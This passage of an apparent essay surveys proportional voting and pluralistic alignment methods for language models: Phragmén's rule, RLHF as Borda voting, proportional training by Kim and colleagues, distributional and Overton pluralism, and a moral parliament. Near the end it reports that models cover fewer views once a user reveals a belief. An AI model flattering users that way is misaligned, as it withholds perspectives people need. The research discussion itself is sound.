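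Turn-taking can also make an AI's output incoherent. Peters, who has suggested similar methods for RLHF, discusses merging several language models by letting them vote on each fragment of text. A model with little weight can be outvoted in the middle of a sentence. After it has lost many votes, its proposals may follow the text so far and stop reflecting its own view. Voting on whole sentences would avoid the interruptions, but two models would rarely propose the same sentence, so the vote could no longer show where they agree.

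### Rounds with different stakes

Phragmén's rule counts every round equally, so C's one turn may fall on a trivial decision. C's members can partly avoid this by approving nothing until something important comes up. If they abstain for 96 rounds in the example above, their load is still zero while everyone else's is 180, and they can then win the last four of the 100 rounds. The formal guarantee doesn't cover this, because it counts only rounds in which a group agrees on an option. Saving turns also requires knowing roughly what is coming. Corrupted participants can save turns as easily as reformers can, and four turns saved for the most dangerous decisions could do far more harm than four ordinary ones.

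Agreeing with other people can also use up a group's claim. If everyone approves the same option in round 7 of the example, load is added to the people with the lightest loads first, so all 100 people end the round at 12.6 and C's members lose the advantage they built up over six defeats. Their turn then comes between rounds 30 and 32 instead of between rounds 23 and 25. If they had pretended not to approve, the option would have won anyway and their turn would have come in round 24. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) mentions a fairness condition from earlier work that would rule this out by requiring that uncontroversial decisions not affect other rounds. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule in their setting can remove every incentive to misreport, and that the order in which questions come up creates another opportunity for manipulation.

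Proportionality can also reduce the total number of approvals. In the example, majority rule satisfies 60 people in each of 25 rounds, or 1,500 approvals. Phragmén's rule yields 15 × 60 + 9 × 36 + 1 × 4 = 1,228, which is 18% fewer. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) defines and bounds this kind of loss. The loss may be small in practice because real groups overlap. On ballots from US elections in California and Colorado, one of Chandak and colleagues' proportional rules shared satisfaction more equally than choosing the most popular option each time, with almost no loss on average.

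Most of the newest work strengthens the guarantees without weighing stakes. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) offers a guarantee for groups whose members agree only partly. Suppose six of ten voters share a four-round programme, and the most who agree on any option in each round are 4, 3, 3 and 2. The group could collect at most 12 approvals. Dividing by the ten voters gives 1.2, so at least one member must approve at least one decision. An auditor can check this condition quickly, and a failed check identifies a group that got too little, which would help reformers who suspect that a system is ignoring them. But Teh still measures satisfaction by counting approved rounds, and the method for finding an outcome needs every ballot in advance, which a car facing emergencies would not have. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026)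 replaces approvals with rankings, which show a voter's preferences within a round but not how much that round matters compared with the others.

Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting issues by importance as an extension. Someone would have to set the weights, and people who overlook a moral wrong are unlikely to rate decisions about it as important.

Skowron (2026), in *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities*, comes closer by letting voters score how much each option matters to them. Voters earn virtual money at the same constant rate and pool it to buy options. They can pass up an option if they may soon be able to afford a better one, so C's members could save for the issue they care about most without abstaining.

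When the method covers a series of separate decisions, every option costs the same, whether it affects millions of people or is trivial. A larger group that cares just as much about a decision as a smaller one can usually raise the money sooner. Skowron tested the rules on city budgets, where the options are known beforehand, not on moral judgments.

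## Training a language model in proportion to its raters' preferences

Phragmén's rule protects a minority by keeping a record of who has lost before, but ordinary language model training keeps no such record. Developers pool comparisons from many annotators, train the model once, and use it to answer everybody. A minority's influence depends on how training uses the pooled comparisons.

### How 51% of annotators can get every answer

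Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that idealised RLHF follows the Borda rule. When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, its scores predict the correct average win rate for each response, meaning how often annotators prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. If that rate is 70%, the scores also predict 70%. A higher score always gives a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by their actual win rates, which is the Borda order.

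As the earlier 60–40 example showed, training that pushes hard towards high scores can give a majority near-total control, and this can happen even with a 51–49 split. If 51 annotators prefer response *a*, 49 prefer response *b* and training only maximises the score, the model will always give *a*, because sometimes giving *b* would lower the score. If training also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and that model gives each response half the time, the trained model gives *a* 51% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 100.

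Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied a model without this push, which chooses between two options with the probabilities its fitted scores imply. They proved that everyone then does as well on average as if the system copied a random annotator's choice for each query. The proof assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of fixed features and that users' queries resemble the training queries.

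Nash learning from human feedback compares responses directly instead of scoring each one. Two versions of the model each produce a response, and each version's payoff is the chance that a random annotator prefers its response to the other's. The goal of training is a version that no rival can beat more than half the time. This method better handles cases where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which a single score cannot represent. According to Halpern and colleagues, it also has the smallest worst-case loss of total welfare among methods that rely on one anonymous comparison per person.

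However, it doesn't help the 49. A version that gives *b* with probability q would win 0.5 − 0.01q of its contests against a version that always gives *a*. That is less than half for any q above zero, so the trained model always gives *a*.

Voting theorists call the result of this game a maximal lottery. It mixes responses only when none of them beats all the others, and even then the proportions need not match how many people rank each response first. Suppose 45 people rank three responses *a-b-c*, 35 rank them *b-c-a* and 20 rank them *c-a-b*. Then *a* beats *b* by 65 to 35, *b* beats *c* by 80 to 20, and *c* beats *a* by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery picks response *a* 60% of the time, *b* 10% and *c* 30%, although 35 people rank *b* first and only 20 rank *c* first.

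Both methods are also fragile when preferences are nearly tied. If the population splits 51–49 in favor of *a* and a developer samples 1,000 people at random, there is about a 25% chance that most of the sample prefers *b*, and the model could then give *b* every time.

### Tracking each rater across prompts

Peters gives the example of a group of raters in which 60% strongly dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If a majority decides each prompt separately, every combined ranking will place responses with emojis lower. Peters suggests treating each prompt as a round of a proportional vote and tracking how each rater responded to different prompts. Raters who had lost on earlier prompts would then count for more on later ones, and responses with emojis would be ranked higher on about 40% of prompts.

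To train a model proportionally, developers would need datasets that show which rater gave which answer. Each rater also judges only a few prompts, which makes it hard to give a small group its share of the decisions. Peters warns that proportionality might be lost later, when developers fit the reward model or train the language model against it.

If the pro-emoji examples fall on random prompts, the reward model can't predict which prompts they are. It will learn a general 60–40 preference against emojis, and training that maximises the score will remove every emoji. The remedy therefore also needs a training method that preserves the 60–40 split.

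Another difficulty is that raters' choices mix taste with judgments of quality. If 4% of raters think that 7 × 8 is 54, the model shouldn't agree with them 4% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) relates this to why designers ask annotators. If annotators supply evidence that the designers could not get on their own, the pool should be diverse enough to catch a wide range of harms, but it need not be proportional. If annotators have authority over how the model behaves, representation is a matter of fairness.

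Reformers would do better if designers treated their reports as evidence, because a wrong they have noticed is just as real whether four people report it or forty. But designers may overlook the same wrong as everyone else, and so fail to recognise the reports as evidence.

### What pairwise comparisons cannot reveal

Following one randomly chosen person, an option that came up for driverless cars, is exactly proportional. Its formal name is random dictatorship.

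*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kihyun Kim, Jiawei Zhang, Asuman Ozdaglar and Pablo Parrilo) proves that no method can follow this rule if its only data is the fraction of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair. The proof compares two populations. In the first, a third of the people rank three responses *a-b-c*, a third *b-a-c* and a third *c-a-b*. In the second, two thirds rank them *a-b-c* and one third *c-b-a*. In both populations, *a* beats *b*, *a* beats *c* and *b* beats *c*, each time by two to one. Yet a third of the first population ranks *b* first, while nobody in the second does.

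Knowing which comparisons came from the same person helps a developer train a model proportionally. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit separate preferences for each person. They prove that a single model can then match the average benefit everyone would get from random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

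Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. If nearly everyone slightly prefers a policy that would greatly harm a small group, the rule will nearly always choose that policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no upper limit on how much total welfare it can lose compared with the best possible choice. Such extreme cases didn't arise in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. But *Optimal Voting* (2026) shows that if voters are independent and no option has an advantage from the start, random dictatorship has the highest expected welfare of any lottery that scores options by their place in people's rankings. Some non-random rules still do at least as well.

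### Answering in proportion to the weakest result

Kim and colleagues designed a method for developers who have only the pairwise totals:

1. For each pair of responses, estimate what fraction of people prefers each one.
2. For each response, find its lowest support in any of these head-to-head contests, and call it u.
3. Give each response with probability u divided by the sum of all the u's.

The method works because people whose favourite is B prefer it to every rival, so they count towards B's support in every contest. B's share of first choices therefore can't be larger than its support in its weakest contest.

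Suppose the 60 supporters of A rank the responses A-B-C, the 36 supporters of B rank them B-A-C, and the 4 supporters of C rank them C-B-A.

| Response | Support against A | Support against B | Support against C | u | Probability | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 96% | 0.60 | 57.7% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 96% | 0.40 | 38.5% | 36% |
| C | 4% | 4% | – | 0.04 | 3.8% | 4% |

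B gets slightly more than its share because C's supporters prefer B to A, and the totals don't show that B isn't their favourite.

Every response is guaranteed at least 1/(sum of the u's) of its share. In this example the u's add up to 1.04, so each response gets at least 96% of its share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone. With only two responses, the u's always add up to 1, and a 51–49 split produces *a* 51% of the time and *b* 49%.

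The guarantee can be much weaker when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method that uses only pairwise totals can guarantee every view more than 2/M of its share. With 20 responses, that limit is a tenth of the view's share.

A view can also get far more than its share. If 25 views have 4% support each, and everyone who doesn't hold one of them, C, ranks it second, then C beats every rival by 96 to 4. C gets half of all answers, while each of the other views gets 2.1%. That may be welcome if C is a sensible compromise, but reformers who hold one of the other views lose nearly half their influence to it.

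### Moving back towards majority rule

Some developers may still want the model to favour the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response head-to-head. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always choose this winner and also guarantee every view some positive fraction of its share. If raters split 60–40 between two responses, always choosing the winner gives the 40% nothing, which is less than any positive fraction of their share.

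They offer a compromise, in which the probability of each response is proportional to

u × e^(ku).

The developer chooses k. When k is zero, the method is the same as the one above. As k grows, the model comes closer to always giving the response with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 57.7% | 38.5% | 3.8% |
| k = 1 | 63.1% | 34.5% | 2.4% |
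| k = 10 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.02% |

Between k = 0 and k = 10, B loses nearly four fifths of its influence and C loses more than 99%. A developer who chose k by looking only at the two largest groups could remove nearly all of a small group's influence without noticing.

### What a group can gain by lying

Participants may misreport their preferences to gain influence, and under RLHF this can be very effective. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30 people rank three responses *a-b-c*, 45 rank them *b-a-c* and 25 rank them *c-a-b*. On average, a person ranks *a* above 1.30 other responses and *b* above 1.20, so *a* wins under the Borda rule. If the 45 falsely rank *a* last, its average falls to 0.85 and their favourite, *b*, wins, so the model always answers with *b* instead of never doing so.

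With the proportional method, the same lie would raise *b* from 36% of the answers to 45%, which is exactly its supporters' share. Kim and colleagues prove a general limit. If a group makes up a fraction w of the population, then whatever it reports, its favourite gets a probability of at most

u / (u + 1 − w).

For C in the main example, this is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96), or 4%, compared with the 3.8% it gets by being honest. The same holds for any group when everyone outside it prefers a particular rival to the group's favourite. So if corrupted participants want something that everybody else rejects, lying can bring them up to their share but not above it.

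The limit is looser for a response that many outsiders also like. For a group of 4%, it can rise to about 51%.

It also assumes a fixed list of responses. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. Suppose the list contains ten paraphrases of C's answer and people treat them alike. Each has a u of 0.04, so together they get 0.40 / 1.40, or 29%, of the answers with the support of only 4% of the people. Anyone who could add candidate responses could multiply a view's influence without persuading anyone. Developers could merge the copies first, but near-copies are harder to detect than exact ones.

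Fake accounts would also get around the limit, because they increase w. And corrupted participants who sincerely hold their views get their 4% without lying.

### Tests on films, colours and writing styles

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons and used them to train a system to recommend films. They measured the system's win rate, which is how often people preferred its recommendation to a randomly chosen film. They also measured what fraction of its share the worst-treated group received, where a group is everyone with the same favourite film.

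They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. One test used 10 questions about favourite colours and 1,000 simulated raters. Two others used about 52,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1 in place of human raters, and grouped the raters by the level of expertise or the style they preferred. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. Win rates in these tests are measured against the model before fine-tuning.

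| Test | Method | Win rate | Worst-treated group's fraction of its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Films | Proportional, k = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Films | Proportional, largest k | 0.778 | 0 |
| Colours | DPO | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Colours | Proportional, k = 0 | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| Expertise | DPO | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Expertise | Proportional, k = 0 | 0.761 | 0.143 |
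| Style | DPO | 0.848 | 0.379 |
| Style | Proportional, k = 0 | 0.840 | 0.501 |

For film recommendations, the proportional method gave every group at least about half its share, but its win rate was not far above the 0.5 that random recommendations would get. Lying gained a group 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the proportional method with k = 1.

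The language model results are weaker. On colours, the worst-treated group got only 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under DPO. On expertise and style, the two methods differed much less. Using GPT-4.1 to sort the model's answers into groups also added noise. Kim and colleagues call the results initial evidence that the method works at scale. None of the tests involved a moral disagreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that nobody has yet applied methods of this kind to broadly available models.

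### Keeping raters' disagreement in the data

A simpler step for a developer is to stop replacing disagreement with the majority's choice. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how this affects a model's behaviour. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. The 1,761 responses had about three raters each, and raters disagreed in 85% of cases. Men, for example, rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did.

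Ali and colleagues turned the toxicity ratings into training data in five ways and used DPO to fine-tune seven models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored how toxic the models' answers were.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's rating | 0.146 |
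| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative about safety and that including more perspectives made the models safer.

This is good evidence against discarding ratings, but weaker evidence for giving raters proportional influence. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it merges all the raters into one. Using one rater per response, which gives each view its share of the labels on average, did slightly worse than majority voting. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the model followed any minority's preferences.

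The treatment of labels could matter more for a small minority than these averages suggest. If three random people judge each response and 4% of the population holds view C, C's supporters will be in the majority on only about 0.5% of responses. Majority voting would therefore remove nearly nine tenths of their influence before training begins.

### Several reward models instead of one

Some researchers preserve disagreement among raters by training more than one reward model. In a small controlled test, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues separated groups with different preferences at the reward-learning stage (*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, 2026). Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

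Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) represent raters' preferences proportionally without knowing who the raters are or dividing them into groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, they train a small set of reward models and give each one a weight. If 30% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with about 30% of the total weight should score it higher. The developer can then train a language model on each reward model and answer each request with one of these language models, picked at random according to the weights.

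The reward models in the set are trained one at a time. The first learns from the actual split of votes instead of the majority's choice. Each later one concentrates on the comparisons where the set so far is furthest from the actual split, and all the weights are recalculated after each addition. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the splits better than any single reward model that always picks a winner could. Improvement tailed off at around six models.

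A small set of rankings may leave out a small group. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* studies how to summarise many people's rankings in a few, all with equal weight. This can always be done so that when a large enough group puts the same options on top, a proportional number of the summary rankings do too. But with eight rankings, a group needs an eighth of the population to be sure of one, and C's four people in a hundred would need a set of 25. No method can always preserve the split on every pair of options as well, unless people's preferences follow certain regular patterns, such as everyone preferring options close to their own position on a left–right line.

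Unequal weights would let a small set include C with a weight of 4%, but the developer might then remove it on purpose. Halpern and colleagues worry that a set could include an extreme reward model, which might give high scores to behaviour most annotators would strongly reject. They prove that developers can remove such outliers and still match the votes closely. They identify outliers by how often a reward model's ranking of a random pair of responses differs from a random person's.

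In the example with rankings A-B-C, B-A-C and C-B-A, a reward model for C disagrees with a random person 84% of the time if all three pairs are equally common. A reward model for A disagrees 16% of the time, the lowest rate possible. A developer who removes every model that disagrees more than five times as often as A's would remove C's. The remaining two, with weights of 62.5% and 37.5%, still match the real vote on every pair to within four percentage points, so the set looks almost as representative as before. Because the test depends only on how often a reward model disagrees with people, it would remove C's model whether its four supporters were reformers or corrupted participants.

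## Matching how often a population gives each answer

The training methods above infer people's views from raters' choices between responses. If a survey already shows what share of people gives each answer, a developer can aim to match those shares directly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this aim distributional pluralism. A model achieves it when it is as likely to give each answer to a prompt as a chosen reference population is. In the earlier example of 100 people, such a model's answers would split 60/36/4 between views A, B and C.

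They also define two other aims. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time, requires a model to set out every reasonable answer in one response. Steerable pluralism requires it to adopt a particular view faithfully on request. If a million people ask whether eating meat is wrong, a distributionally pluralistic model answers yes to some and no to others, while an Overton-pluralistic model gives everyone the case for each reasonable position. A user could ask a steerable model for a Buddhist's answer or a cattle farmer's.

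### Measuring the match

One simple measure is total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the total:

TV = ½ × Σ |share of people − share of the model's answers|.

Suppose a model answers A 95% of the time, B 5% and C never. Its distance from the population's 60/36/4 split is ½ × (0.35 + 0.31 + 0.04) = 0.35, so 35 of every 100 answers would have to change to match the population. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the model gives only answers that nobody in the population gives.

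C's complete disappearance accounts for just 0.02 of that 0.35. Other models show how little the score depends on a small group:

| Model's answers (A/B/C) | Distance from 60/36/4 | What C gets |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5/0 | 0.35 | Nothing |
| 33/33/33 | 0.29 | Eight times its share |
| 60/40/0 | 0.04 | Nothing |
| 56/36/8 | 0.04 | Twice its share |

A model that picks an answer at random scores better than the overconfident one in the first row. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the distance is small even though the model omits an answer that 10% of people chose, and recommends checking rare answers separately. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure, would detect the omission because it can become infinite when a model never gives an answer that some people give.

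A perfect overall match can also hide errors about particular groups. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, two groups of equal size choose an answer 80% and 20% of the time, and a model answering for each group reverses the figures. The overall share is 50% either way, so the overall distance is zero, but the distance within each group is 0.6.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked a model to state what percentage of people would choose each survey answer, and compared its estimates with real answers from 66 countries and regions. The estimates for Mongolia were the second closest, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians happened to split almost evenly between the answers, so the model may have matched them by spreading its guesses evenly rather than by understanding them.

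### How alignment training changes the spread of answers

Before alignment training, a language model has only learned to predict text. If internet users answer a question in different ways, it predicts best by giving each answer a probability that matches how often people write it. Sorensen and colleagues suspected that methods such as RLHF weaken this tendency. They compared several models, before and after alignment training, with survey answers from three countries, and every model was further from the human answers afterwards. For Google's Gemma 7B, the Jensen–Shannon distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52.

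Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked at what replaced the lost variety. They asked versions of Llama 2 each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions five times and had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The original model mostly took one side. After alignment training, most answers presented both sides (more Overton pluralism), and repeated answers to a question were more alike (less distributional pluralism). GPT-4 rated the information that disappeared as mostly unhelpful.

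An answer that presents two sides may still leave out a third. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans to rate how well answers from eight models represented their own views on 60 questions. The participants also voted on each other's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group participants with similar views. They counted a view as covered if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. Each model covered an average of 35% to 41% of the views on a question, and 69% were covered by at least one of the eight models.

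Newer experiments measure a model's knowledge of public opinion separately from how it answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models before and after post-training (the stage that includes alignment training) on 59 questions about the economy. In one task, the model answered many times as if it were a survey participant, and in the other it directly estimated the percentage of people who gave each answer. The table gives the average total variation distance from real answers, so lower is better.

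| Model | Answering as a participant: before → after | Estimating percentages: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 → 0.458 | 0.236 → 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 → 0.372 | 0.278 → 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 → 0.427 | 0.223 → 0.185 |

Giving every answer equal probability would score 0.271. After post-training, all three models did much worse than that when they answered as participants, even though the researchers had increased the randomness of their answers. Two of the three got better at estimating the percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, estimated them best, scoring 0.142, but nobody outside Anthropic could run the comparison on the version from before post-training.

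Liu and colleagues found a similar gap. On 37% of questions, models asked to predict a particular group's opinion gave a different answer from the one they rated most common. A developer could have the model estimate the percentage of people who would give each answer, which is the better source, and then draw one answer at random in those proportions. C would then be chosen as often as the model estimated.

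### Whether a learned match carries over to new questions

A developer can't survey the public on everything that users might ask. Distributional training is therefore useful mainly if a model that learns to match the public's spread of answers on some questions also matches it on others.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model to match how often people gave each answer in American opinion surveys. Of the 1,506 multiple-choice questions, 70% were used for training and 15% were kept for the final test. Jo measured the gap between the model's answers and the survey shares with Wasserstein distance, under which confusing "a top priority" with "should not be done" counts as a larger error than confusing it with "important". The average distance was 0.22 before training. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the training questions and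 0.13 on unseen ones. Making the original model's answers more random, with the best single setting for all questions, reduced the distance only to 0.17.

Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. The match improved in nearly every pairing, and most between related topics. For instance, training on politics helped with questions about trust in institutions.

The match did not obviously extend to ordinary conversation. Jo asked the survey-trained model eight open questions, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 answers to each. The answers were not discernibly different from the original model's. The training had only adjusted how often the model chose letters such as A, B or C, and users who want moral advice rarely supply lettered options.

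Short open answers were harder to match. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. On new questions, training reduced the total variation distance from 0.74 to 0.67. For about a fifth of those questions, the trained model still gave no answer that matched any of the people's answers.

Both kinds of training had side effects. The survey-trained model did worse on most of the general-knowledge topics sampled. The model trained on *Family Feud* did better on those, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines.

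More varied training data may help. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys and random numbers. They gave a model a description of each task followed by several answers in random order, and trained it to predict each answer. Since the model can't reliably predict which answer comes next, it does best by learning how often each one occurs. On datasets from sources outside the training data, the trained model often matched the distribution of answers more closely than the original model did. The researchers believe no earlier method had achieved this.

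The amount of data matters too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports training four models on three large surveys. After about 3,000 examples, the typical variety of their answers stayed within 10% of the human level. With fewer examples, one small model temporarily lost more than half its original variety on one survey. But a model can match the population's variety without giving each view its correct share. A model that answered A 4% of the time, B 36% and C 60% would have exactly the same variety as the population in the example.

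Liu and colleagues avoid retraining by combining the percentages a model states with the probabilities behind its actual answers:

combined share = w × probability of actually answering + (1 − w) × stated percentage.

The weight w is chosen so that the most common answer in the mixture is usually the one the model would give. Across six models and three datasets, this agreement rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the distance from human opinion increased from 0.288 to 0.338. A weight fitted on one dataset nearly always worked well on another. The mixture represents the model more accurately but doesn't make it more proportional, because the model's most likely answer remains the most common one even where the public prefers another.

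### Choosing the reference population

Sorensen and colleagues point out that distributional pluralism needs a target population, and ask who that should be for a general system like ChatGPT. Suppose view C has 4% support in a country of 60 million people and 60% support in a country of 5 million. A model for the larger country would give C's answer 4% of the time. A model for both countries would give it about 8% of the time if it weighted every person equally, and 32% of the time if it weighted the two countries equally. All three models are proportional, but C's influence varies eightfold depending on which people are counted and how they are weighted.

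Choosing a population to match also means choosing a date. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared their models with a survey from 2019, although the models had learned from text written up to 2024 or 2025. Even a perfect match to a survey taken only once would leave out any support that reformers gained afterward.

A survey's list of answers can also exclude reformers' views. As Wu and Bodhwani note, people can't choose a view that nobody offers them. If a survey in the 1780s had asked only whether Parliament should regulate slave ships more strictly or leave them alone, it would have shown no support for abolition.

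*Family Feud*'s open questions avoid this problem, but Jo's model matched people worst on them. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) proposes replacing opinion surveys with a model's predictions of what different demographic groups think, combined using data on the make-up of the population. As with countries voting on driverless cars, a model that predicts each group's typical views could miss the reformers in every group.

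### What a user gets from a single answer

Even if a model perfectly matches the right population, people who hear C's view aren't told that only 4% of the population shares it. If a million people each ask the same moral question once, 40,000 hear that view, and the other 960,000 may never learn that it exists. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism can't succeed across a population if it fails in individual conversations.

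Users who ask several related questions may get answers that don't fit together. If a model draws a view separately for each of three questions, all three answers come from the same view only 0.6³ + 0.36³ + 0.04³, or about 26%, of the time. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) found that models that answered a survey's questions in sequence captured the relationships between answers better than models that treated each question separately, but were usually worse at matching the share of people who gave each answer. A developer could instead have the model draw one view per conversation, in which case 4% of users would get only C's answers.

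If C's supporters are reformers, those 40,000 people hear an objection they might otherwise have missed. But if flattery has corrupted them, the 40,000 people hear that outsiders deserve no consideration, from a system they may trust. The system would also repeat people's factual errors, such as a belief that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a distributional model will repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their support, and suggest limiting it to reasonable answers.

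Matching how often people hold a view also doesn't show that a model can explain the view. Wu and Bodhwani treat reasons as a separate matter that needs its own evidence. This gap is serious for reformers, because they have to persuade people. The diagram of the slave ship Brookes, for example, gave people a reason to oppose the slave trade. A model trained on survey shares may learn that 4% of people pick option C without learning why.

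### Whether an Overton answer serves reformers better

If the same million users got an Overton answer that included C, all of them would read the reformers' objection and the reasons for it. If each user instead got only one view, one in 25 would read C's. C's view might be more persuasive alone than beside A's and B's, but it would have to persuade 25 times as large a share of its readers to win over as many people.

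Whether C appears in the answer may depend on how developers score coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' main score counts each view equally, but they also offer a version that weights views by their support. An answer that covers A and B but omits C would get 0.67 on the main score and 0.96 on the weighted one. Training a model on the weighted score would therefore give it little reward for including C.

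Small groups are also hard to measure. Each question in the study had about 60 participants, so two or three people would have held a view with 4% support. If the sorting identified them as a group, their ratings alone would decide whether an answer represented that view.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models to cover more views in one response. In its evaluation, the AI judge is no longer asked whether a particular user would feel represented, but whether the response includes that user's perspective. The new question suits an answer with several views, but it is an easier test because a response can include a view in a form that its supporters would reject.

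Developers who want their models to seem neutral may have a reason to leave views out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that, across seven models, those covering more views tended to be rated as more politically slanted by people in another study (coverage and neutrality had a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a general pattern, but a bland answer could plausibly look neutral because it omits minority views.

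Flattery is another obstacle. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer views after a user revealed their own belief. Reformers most need to reach people who disagree with them, but those people would be less likely to see the reformers' objection if they told the model their view.

Somebody must also decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They suggest that developers could poll people about which answers are reasonable, require a minimum level of support, or filter answers in some other way. A 5% minimum would remove C from every answer, while a 3% minimum would leave it in all of them. Either way, the result would be the same for reformers and corrupted participants.

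The evidence test could distinguish between them, unless the people judging the evidence share the majority's blind spot, as a panel of British merchants in the 1780s might have.

A generous standard also lets in corrupted views, and an Overton answer shows them to every user. But it shows them beside the arguments against them, which should make them less dangerous than when a model presents them as its own answer. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window could give weak views false balance. They mention one remedy, stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but say that models struggled with this in 2024. Estimates of support still seem too rough to reliably tell a 4% view from a 10% one, given Claude Opus 4.6's average error of 0.142.

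An Overton answer can help reformers persuade people, but it can't settle what an AI should do. For example, an AI agent that buys food for a school can explain three views about eating meat, but it still has to choose what to order.

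## A parliament of moral theories that votes by lottery

The agent buying a school's food has the same problem as a person who can't decide which moral theory is right. Someone may think that eating meat is probably fine but might be a serious wrong, and they still have to choose what to eat. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested that such a person should imagine a parliament in which each theory they find plausible gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

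Bostrom, a philosopher who developed the idea with Toby Ord, gave the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism (people should pursue their own interests) and 10% in total utilitarianism (they should maximise everyone's combined well-being). The parliament would mostly let this person live selfishly. But the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on everyday matters to win on the issue they care about most, so the person might donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival. Bostrom presented the model as a roughly correct metaphor and asked readers to improve it.

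### A lottery that never takes place

Newberry and Ord's fuller version uses the vote-share lottery described earlier, which they call proportional chances voting. Before voting, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.

However, the delegates only believe that a lottery will decide. The parliament actually enacts whichever option gets the most votes, so view C's 4% chance exists only in the delegates' expectations.

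Suppose views A, B and C have 60, 36 and 4 delegates. Each group of delegates values its own option at 1 and its rivals' options at 0, and someone proposes a compromise, D, that A's and B's delegates both value at 0.8. In a lottery without a deal, A's delegates can expect 0.6 and B's 0.36. Both groups do better with D, so they vote for it, and it wins by 96 to 4. If A's delegates had known that the largest group would win, they would have had no reason to settle for D.

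The majority wins the final count, so C's real influence comes from what it can get by bargaining. If C's delegates also vote for D, they remove a supposed 4% chance of an outcome that A's delegates consider worthless, which raises A's expected result from 0.768 to 0.8. A's delegates should therefore give up something worth up to 0.032 to them in return, a small concession because C's group is small.

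### Kira's dinner

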